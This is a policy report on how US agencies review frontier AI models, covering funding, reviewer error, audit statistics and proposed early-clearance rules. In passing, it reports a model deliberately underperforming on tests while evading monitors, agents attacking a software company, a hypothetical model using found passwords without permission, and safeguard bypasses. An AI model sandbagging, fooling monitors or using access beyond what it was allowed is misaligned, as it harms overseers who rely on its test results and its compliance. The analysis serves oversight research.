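The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until autumn 2026, is the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the amount has not changed in three fiscal years.

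Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year government loan. By its count, the UK's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff and almost six times as much money, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

The difference may already show in the results. Transformer looked at the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Both companies list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. The centre may have found problems that the companies did not list, but outsiders can't check because in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

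CAISSI has no permanent director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). CAISSI's acting director is now the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

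It is also unclear who is in charge of the staff. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

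The centre's lack of influence has been a problem. In June it appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted the model, but according to Transformer the results had little effect on the decision. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings. Even a thorough review can therefore end in routine approval if the people who decide don't use it.

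A House bill would give the centre $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will need closer to $100 million. At a July hearing that FedScoop covered, Kratsios told him that the government struggles to recruit testing experts because they can easily earn more in private companies. Even with the money, adding a second team could take some time.

CAISSI's budget is only part of US review capacity. Warner's July bill and the Gottheimer-Lawler bill would have the NSA do the reviews. The NSA is far larger than CAISSI, but its staffing is classified.

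### How reviewers miss rare dangers

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Volunteers' miss rate was about four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

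*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that journals published mainly the striking results. More than half of the eligible comparisons were also left out because they lacked the necessary data.

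Reviewers are partly right to need stronger evidence when dangerous models are rare. If one model in a thousand is dangerous, a strange test result is more likely to be a false alarm than if half were. But a false alarm adds a few days of testing, while a missed danger could cost billions, so reviewers should follow up alarms even though many will turn out to be false.

The best evidence from people doing their real jobs is in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Even with these additions, about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers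 missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory.

The researchers acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. They found more cancers there, even though these conditions might have made them less careful.

Other studies of professionals have found less evidence that they miss more abnormalities when these are rare. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (2011), Reed, Ryan and colleagues showed 22 experienced radiologists the same chest X-rays twice and usually told them to expect a different number of abnormal ones each time. Accuracy did not change significantly, but the radiologists spent longer on each image when they expected more abnormalities. Half of the images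 were abnormal both times, so the study didn't test what happens when abnormalities are actually rare. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), Nakashima and colleagues also found no increase in misses among radiologists, though their task may have been too easy to show one.

An earlier laboratory study by David Gur's team found that readers' overall ability to separate normal from abnormal images did not decline when abnormalities were rare. *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) reanalysed the data and found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted. According to Evans and colleagues, this shift fits a change in how much evidence the readers wanted. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found a similar shift among airport security officers in a simulated screening task. Working screeners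 therefore seem to become more reluctant to report rare targets, but how many more they miss in practice is less certain.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each attempt whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a 2025 study of medical professionals and novices looking for abnormal blood cells, found little or no effect in either group without feedback. When feedback was given, the effect was smaller in the professionals than in the novices.

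Unlike someone who looks at an X-ray for a few seconds, people reviewing an AI system work in a group, have days and numerical scores, and may not learn for months whether a clearance was a mistake. These differences could weaken the low prevalence effect. The closest match in this research may be fingerprint examination, where examiners compare two prints much as a reviewer compares a variant with its baseline. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* found the effect in trainees as well as novices, but did not test practising examiners.

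Some dangers are also much rarer than others. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI reviewer that finds a hacking problem every few months could stay alert to hacking and still overlook the first model that is dangerous in biology.

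A heavy workload can cause misses even when targets are as common as before. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* followed screeners at an international airport for four months. When the load was low or average, they kept finding the same share of targets. When it was high, they spent less time on each image and found fewer. The screeners seem to have traded accuracy for speed themselves, whereas in the queue example a manager did so deliberately by shortening reviews. A supervisor who looked only at the screeners' queue would have seen an improvement.

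Researchers have had little success with remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and others tried, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was interrupting the ordinary work with a burst of frequent targets and feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

### Applicants, critics and widening categories

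A reviewer depends on the developer for much of its evidence. The developer supplies the model, describes what has changed and usually reports its own test results. Boeing described the 737 MAX software as a modification of an existing system, which shows how an applicant's account can influence a review. The Associated Press reports that AI companies can limit what independent evaluators see and can skip their evaluations.

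Reviewers can come to depend on a developer's figures without anyone intending it. Suppose a reviewer repeats a developer's tests on 20 releases and gets the same results each time. Skipping the repeat on the next release saves several days and seems to lose nothing. But without repeating the tests, the reviewer has no way to notice an error in the developer's figures, whether accidental or deliberate. CrowdStrike similarly relied on earlier successes before its faulty update.

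A summary of scores also leaves out problems that the full record would reveal. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Reading every step takes far longer, so it is an obvious task for reviewers to skip when the queue is long.

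Outside auditors could reduce the dependence on developers. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from early December, says companies that signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether the companies are following the accord. But a company can replace its auditor, so the auditor may hesitate to report bad news.

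Reviewers also hear much more from people who want a release than from people whom a delay protects, because a developer knows what each day of delay costs it, while a hospital never learns that a longer review would have prevented an attack on it. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the department to work with the company on reopening access, according to Transformer. They may well have been right, since many customers had lost a service they relied on, but their intervention shows that a company's objections to delay can reach the top of the government.

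Deadlines add to the pressure to approve, which may explain why drugs approved just before a deadline have a higher rate of safety problems. But an incident can reverse the pressure. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face, Obernolte cited the attack as a reason to give CAISI more resources. A reviewer who is too lenient in quiet years may therefore become too strict just after a disaster.

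Fast tracks tend to grow. The EU's simplified merger procedure and the FDA's expedited programmes each grew from under half of approvals to a clear majority. Neither increase proves that standards fell. The European Commission evaluated its procedure before widening it, and drug companies may have started developing more drugs that qualify.

The queue itself gives reviewers a reason to widen a category. If the team in the earlier example starts treating one in ten full files as minor, and minor files have priority, the average wait for the remaining full files drops from 35 days to about 25, and minor files wait slightly less too. Every developer benefits at once, and the only risk is that one of the reclassified models is dangerous. The next borderline case will then look much like the ones the team has already let through.

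One psychological effect may counter the drift to routine approval. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items into two categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. A reviewer that seldom sees a dangerous model might likewise start to treat mildly worrying ones as dangerous, which would narrow the fast track. This could happen inside the office even while outside pressure and the backlog widen the written categories.

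### What a high grant rate can mean

Before 2021 the US merger agencies granted about three-quarters of requests for early termination. That rate could mean that reviewers approved requests with little scrutiny, or that most mergers are harmless and companies with troubling deals seldom ask.

The grant rate alone can't show whether reviewers are screening carefully or approving routinely. The better screen in the earlier example cleared 884 of 1,000 AI models, including 2 of the 20 dangerous ones. A reviewer who reads nothing and clears 884 models at random has the same 88% grant rate but clears about 18 of the dangerous models.

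If the criteria for fast-track clearance are public and easy to check, as market shares are in EU merger review, companies that don't qualify will use the ordinary procedure, and the approval rate can approach 100%. Better criteria therefore make even a careful reviewer's record look more like routine approval, because fewer of the requests deserve refusal.

A low rate of early termination isn't reassuring either. The merger agencies granted none in fiscal 2023 because the practice was suspended, not because they had found something wrong with every deal. The FTC had originally justified the suspension partly by the volume of filings.

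Other figures are a bit more useful. A reviewer could record how often its own tests contradicted the developer's, how often a developer had to fix something before clearance, and how many hours its staff spent on each model. A reviewer that spends two hours on each model and never finds a discrepancy probably isn't examining much. If it spends two weeks on each and still finds nothing, the models may be safe or its tests may be poor.

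To tell these apart, someone independent has to recheck files the reviewer has cleared. The hospital merger study that Khan and her colleagues cited did roughly this by tracking later prices, and the grant rate would not have revealed its result.

Another method is to insert files known to be bad and see whether the reviewer catches them. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could use their inserted mammograms this way, and airports already add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to measure how many their screeners find. This seems better for measuring misses than for preventing them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not help readers find more cancers than having two people read each mammogram.

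An AI reviewer could try this with a deliberately flawed model, such as one trained to write insecure code only when given a trigger phrase. The test would be hard to keep secret, though, because the team in the queue example sees only five files a month, compared with the hundreds of bags an airport screener sees in a shift, and presumably talks to the developer about each one.

### How many cleared files to audit

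An audit repeats the review of some cleared files, chosen at random, to see whether clearance was right. Suppose a reviewer has cleared 100 files and 2 of the clearances were wrong. If auditors check n of the files and always recognise a wrong clearance, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − ((100 − n) × (99 − n)) ÷ (100 × 99)

With 10 audits, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (90 × 89) ÷ 9,900, or about 19%, so the auditors would find nothing wrong about four times out of five.

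| Files audited out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one of the 2 wrong clearances |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 25 | 44% |
| 55 | 80% |
| 78 | 95% |

Auditors must check 55 files, more than half of the total, to have an 80% chance of exposing a wrong clearance. If they recognise a wrong clearance only half the time, auditing 55 files gives them less than a 50% chance of exposing one.

If auditors check n randomly chosen files from a long series and find no wrong clearances, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a reviewer with an error rate of 3/n would pass n random checks only about 5% of the time. Ten clean checks are therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 30%, thirty with about 10%, and three hundred with about 1%.

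A reviewer would need about 1,300 audits without a single failure to show that its fast track is as safe as the better screen from the earlier example, which let through 2 dangerous models among 884 cleared. At four minor files a month, that would take more than 25 years even if auditors checked every file. Auditing so few files can reveal frequent failures but can't show that failures are this rare.

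The rule of three only works if the files are chosen at random. Auditors who pick the most suspicious files will probably find more mistakes, but they can't use the result to estimate how many mistakes are in the rest. They could pick some files at random and others because they look suspicious.

Audits also take time from the people who review new files. In the queue example, a thorough audit of a minor variant might take 18 days, as long as a full review. Auditing one minor file in ten would add about 7 days of work a month. The team already has 24 days of work, so the total would be 31 days in a 30-day month, and the queue would keep growing. The auditors therefore need to be a separate group with its own budget, which would also keep reviewers from checking their own decisions.

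## Rules for granting, checking and reversing early clearance

In the summer of 2026, US officials restricted or reviewed the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI and decided case by case when to stop. They had no published rules, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they stopped too early or too late.

### How three reviews ended in 2026

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, so the restriction was not a pre-release hold. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the department used export-control law to require a licence before Anthropic shared either model with any foreign national. It acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that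 the department's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restriction in two steps. On 26 June his department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for about 100 US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, so the suspension lasted 18 or 19 days, depending on which day counts as the end. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Lutnick's reason in his letter was that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models".

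In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon found, and that it succeeds more than 99% of the time. The company also found that much weaker models could write the same attack code. It adds that CAISI (now CAISSI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The public has only Anthropic's account of those tests, but if the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear how much the new classifier reduced the danger.

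OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers on 26 June, before its public launch on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing one source, says two White House offices requested the limited release. Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* says the Commerce Department had approved a wide launch by 7 July, but this also came from one unnamed person, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. Mint's *OpenAI set for broad GPT-5.6 rollout after US govt nod* adds that CAISI ran the tests and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer questions. The restriction had no fixed end date, so the approval was not early termination in the strict sense.

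The best-documented delay to GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's own. On 7 August, the company slowed the model's development because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the government had also reviewed Astra. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. The company's launch-day *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra's safeguards but does not mention the government review.

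| Model | Who ended the restriction | When | Stated reason | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 30 June, after a partial approval on 26 June | Anthropic's agreement to detect and address risks | Which evidence or promise decided it |
| GPT-5.6 | Commerce Department, according to one unnamed person | By 7 July | None reported | Test results, and how officials judged the first customers |
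| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Presumably by 3 September | None reported | The review's dates, findings and any conditions |

### The dispute over the unpublished framework

The White House does not plan to publish the review framework it completed by August, according to Axios. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is not classified, though its benchmarks and thresholds are. Few details of the framework are known. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said it would not apply to open-weight models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download.

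There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so appear harmless. Models may be able to help, since OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. Published results could also show attackers which methods work. Even Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant who opposes the secrecy, accepts that some technical details should be classified.

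These reasons don't apply to the rules on who decides, how long a review can last and what happens when time runs out. Those rules are also secret, and any official explanation of why is hard to find.

Critics worry most about favouritism. When OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6, Representative Lori Trahan objected that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access", according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Altman supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

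Secrecy also favours the companies that officials have briefed. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 groups on the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The groups argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, because the White House showed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source ones. Semafor points out that a company that has not seen the rules could struggle to decide whether to volunteer.

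Without published criteria, outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike. If Anthropic is right that its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same attack code, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 for something other models on the market could do. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order. The department may have had evidence that the industry lacked.

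In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests a compromise modeled on export controls. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An AI reviewer could likewise publish its rules and the kinds of ability it worries about, but keep the test questions secret. This would answer most of the criticism without giving developers much help in cheating.

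### Deciding which releases qualify

Published criteria would list the kinds of release that may leave a hold early, the evidence the developer must submit, and how far a variant may differ from its baseline. Developers could then plan, and outsiders could ask why one company's variant left the hold on day 9 and another's on day 30.

Developers will build to the criteria. If the criteria allow a variant to score up to 10% above its baseline on hacking, a company might stop training at 9% and put its effort into a dangerous skill they don't cover. The reviewer should therefore be free to refuse a release that meets all the criteria. De Mooy also wants officials to be able to update the criteria as the technology changes. New criteria should apply only to later notices, or a developer could lose its place on the fast track halfway through a hold.

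A list of exclusions would keep some releases off the fast track whatever their scores. It might include:

- downloadable weights;
- a new way of causing harm, such as the ability to telephone people;
- new tools combined with looser safeguards;
- a baseline model involved in a serious incident since its clearance; and
- a developer that recently gave the reviewer false information.

Any list of releases excluded from early clearance will include some harmless ones, such as a small translation model with published weights. These only have to wait out the ordinary hold, while a dangerous release that the list misses might reach the public after a week. So it makes sense to start with a long list and shorten it with experience.

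### Agreement, reasons and publication

Ending a merger review early requires the consent of two agencies, and ending an AI hold early could similarly require the consent of both the NSA and CAISSI. Suppose each agency misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both to consent would then clear only 1% of dangerous models early, but it would keep 19% of harmless ones on hold, nearly twice as many as with one agency.

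The two agencies' mistakes may not be independent, though. If CAISSI simply reads the NSA's results, it will miss any dangerous model the NSA missed, and the second signature will only add delay. Requiring both agencies to agree is therefore worthwhile only if they run different tests. They also answer to the same president. A foreign tester might be more independent, but Mint reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK's AI Security Institute their newest models until the US government has tested them. The British institute tested Astra before release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

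De Mooy wants every review to end with written reasons and one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Written reasons would have helped Anthropic in June, when it had to work out what to fix from verbal evidence and a report it believed was the basis for the order.

Written reasons can become boilerplate, especially when reviewers nearly always grant early clearance. A rule could require the reviewer to state which test result would have led it to refuse, and to show that it ran that test. If it can't name one, it probably gave the clearance as a matter of routine. Details that could help attackers would go only to the developer.

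De Mooy also proposes an appeal to another government authority. Such an appeal would do little for a developer that wants to leave a hold early, because the hold would probably end before the appeal did. It would be more useful against a final refusal or a recall.

Publishing every grant would let outsiders check for favouritism. The reviewer could wait until launch day to publish, so as not to reveal launch plans, and list the tests it completed and skipped. Attackers might use that list to find models that had a light review, although they would probably try any powerful new model anyway. The annual figures De Mooy proposes on the number, length and outcome of reviews would reveal less about any one release, and the government should be able to produce them even under the present voluntary system.

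### Random reviews, recall and conditions

The reviewer could choose one in ten fast-track releases at random for a full review. As the audit arithmetic in the previous section shows, such a small sample provides little information about rare mistakes, but it may deter developers from submitting doubtful releases. If a company submits four doubtful variants, there is a 34% chance that the reviewer will pick at least one (1 − 0.9⁴).

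A random choice would be hard on a developer that did nothing wrong and loses three weeks of sales. For hosted models, the reviewer could allow the release and do the full review afterwards, but any danger the review finds will already have reached users.

Findings made after early clearance are of little use unless the reviewer can recall the model, which means withdrawing the clearance and ordering a full review. The reviewer should publish the grounds for a recall, such as a serious incident, false information from the developer or a failed random review. Congress would have to create the recall power.

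A recall can badly hurt customers who rely on the model. De Mooy points out that in June, organisations using Anthropic's models learned without warning that the government could cut off their access to a critical supplier. The order also had a broader effect than its wording required, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

A recall law should therefore require the narrowest measure that works. The reviewer might first block one function, then limit access to vetted users or return everyone to the baseline, and withdraw the service only if those steps fail. Fable 5 already takes a similar approach to individual requests and passes those it blocks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

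The reviewer can make a recall less likely by attaching conditions to clearance, such as a staged release, a second test after 90 days, or records that help investigators trace misuse. Anthropic already keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help trace misuse, though it admits this hurts its relations with customers.

Officials who can set conditions for early clearance can also use them to ask for favours. When the restriction on its models ended, Anthropic promised dedicated teams to work on priorities shared with the government, and computing power for official testing and research. Anthropic describes these promises as partly a continuation of earlier work, and they may be useful, but outsiders can't tell whether it offered them freely or had to make them to end the restriction. Each condition should address a stated danger, and the reviewer should publish the condition with the grant.

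### Why hosted models should qualify first

Early clearance makes it more likely that a mistake will reach the public, so it should go mainly to releases that the developer can withdraw.

In the earlier example with the weaker screen, waiting was worth $22.6 million and cost $20 million, assuming that an undetected danger would cause $10 billion of harm. Suppose that harm builds up evenly over 100 days, but the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after five. The loss falls to $500 million, waiting is worth only about $1.1 million, and the reviewer should end the hold early. If the developer published the weights instead, the loss would still be $10 billion, and the hold should continue.

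This depends on someone noticing the danger. If nobody noticed it for 90 days, waiting would be worth just over $20 million even for the hosted model, and the power to withdraw it would make almost no difference. Some harm also happens too quickly for a recall to prevent. If attackers did half the damage on the first day, withdrawing the model after five days would still leave a loss of more than $5 billion, and waiting would be worth about $12 million.

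A hosted model should therefore qualify for early clearance only if its developer watches for misuse and can return to a cleared version within hours. Downloadable weights should normally wait the full hold. The main exception would be a model that stays far below every danger threshold even after testers have removed its safeguards and trained it further to bring out dangerous skills. Another might be a model that is no more capable at any dangerous task than one whose weights are already public.

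The White House framework reportedly does the opposite by exempting open-weight models. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that these models don't yet match the best American ones, and that the administration wants to avoid rules so heavy that the US falls behind China. But a weaker model would fall below the framework's capability threshold anyway. The exemption matters only for open models strong enough to exceed the threshold, and mistakes with those models would be the hardest to undo.

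### Keeping the fast track from growing

A limit on the share of releases that leave early would stop the fast track from gradually becoming the normal route, but it would be arbitrary. In the queue example from the previous section, four out of five files were minor variants. If no more than half of all releases could leave early, more than a third of those variants would have to wait even if every one was harmless. Developers would also hurry to file before the reviewer used up the year's allowance.

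The figure would be more useful as a trigger for an audit. If the share rises above an agreed level, outside auditors could check a sample of grants and report whether developers are submitting safer releases or the reviewer has lowered its standards. The reviewer would keep clearing releases during the audit.

An expiry date would force Congress to review the scheme's record before renewing it. De Mooy suggests a trigger that would return the question to the legislature if the reviewer repeatedly failed to report. But Congress might do nothing, and the fast track would then end by accident. Altman told Axios that "it appears to be very hard to get Congress to do big things".

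The law therefore has to specify what continues after the expiry date. If only the fast track lapses, every release gets a full hold, which is slow but safe. The rule for urgent safety patches should be permanent, because losing it would leave people exposed to known hazards. Developers would lobby to renew the fast track even if its record were poor, so the reviewer should have to publish its audit results several months before the vote.

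### Four releases under one procedure

Suppose Congress creates a 30-day hold with these rules, and no model can leave it without clearance. The developer gives notice on day 0. On day 1 the reviewer checks the list of exclusions and makes its random draw, then tests the final version against the baseline. The NSA and CAISSI must agree to any early release; otherwise the hold continues.

One developer submits four releases, all based on a large hosted model that the reviewer cleared in the spring. With its safeguards off, that baseline model broke into a practice network in 40% of attempts. The random draw picks none of the four releases.

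| Release | Decision | Release day |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled smaller model | Hosted version cleared early, downloadable version refused | Day 9 for the hosted version |
| Filter patch | Released on notice, reviewed afterwards | Day 0 |
| Point release with more reinforcement learning | Early clearance refused, cleared after a fix | Day 40 |
| Cleared weights with fewer safeguards | Cleared early for vetted users, with conditions | Day 14 |

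The developer wants to host the distilled model and publish its weights. Publishing weights is on the list of exclusions, so only the hosted version can leave the hold early. In 300 break-in attempts with each model, the distilled model succeeds 31% of the time, compared with 40% for the baseline, and it is no more capable than the baseline in the other dangerous areas. But it refuses only 93% of requests for help with biological weapons, down from 98%. On day 7 the developer adds a filter that brings the rate back to 98%. The reviewer tests the filter for two days, the minimum after a filter change, and both agencies agree to release the hosted version.

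The filter would not protect the downloadable version. The reviewer trains the model further on hacking, as an attacker might, and its success rate rises to 36%. The published limit for downloads is 10%, so the reviewer refuses clearance on day 30. The developer can keep selling the hosted version.

The filter patch is for the baseline model itself. Users have discovered that the model will write attack code if they ask it to repair a damaged program. The developer builds a filter, gives notice and releases it in stages the same day. This meets the patch test because the filter only blocks more requests and adds no features. On day 10 the reviewer finds that the filter misses requests in Portuguese and blocks 6% of ordinary debugging. Neither problem is a reason to remove the filter. The developer can extend it to Portuguese at once but needs the reviewer's agreement to let more debugging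 through. Anthropic reported the same side effect from Fable 5's new classifier and plans to refine it, so requests to loosen a filter would probably be common.

The developer reports a 43% success rate at hacking for the point release, which is within the limit of 44% (10% above the baseline). The reviewer gives both models better tools and gets 58% for the new one and 45% for the baseline, a relative increase of 29%. On day 7 the reviewer refuses early clearance, citing those scores. On day 20 it finds that during long tasks the new model sometimes comes across passwords and uses them without permission. The developer delivers a retrained version on day 26. Retrained weights need at least two weeks of testing, so the earliest release moves to day 40. The retrained version passes and becomes the baseline for later variants.

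In the last case, the developer wants to offer the spring model without its hacking filters to 40 hospitals and security firms. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners in much the same way. The reviewer confirms that the weights are unchanged and reuses its spring results, because it ran those tests with the safeguards off. It spends most of its time vetting the customers. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Under a rule of that kind, 34 of the 40 show that they defend systems they own or have a contract to protect, and the reviewer rejects the other six.

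The NSA is ready to agree on day 10, but CAISSI finds that switching off the hacking filters has also weakened the biological weapons filter. The developer repairs it on day 12, and both agencies agree two days later. They allow hosted access only, require the developer to keep records for 90 days, and schedule another test at the end of that period. On day 50, criminals take over an account at one of the security firms. The reviewer orders the developer to cut off that firm, and the other 33 organisations keep their access.
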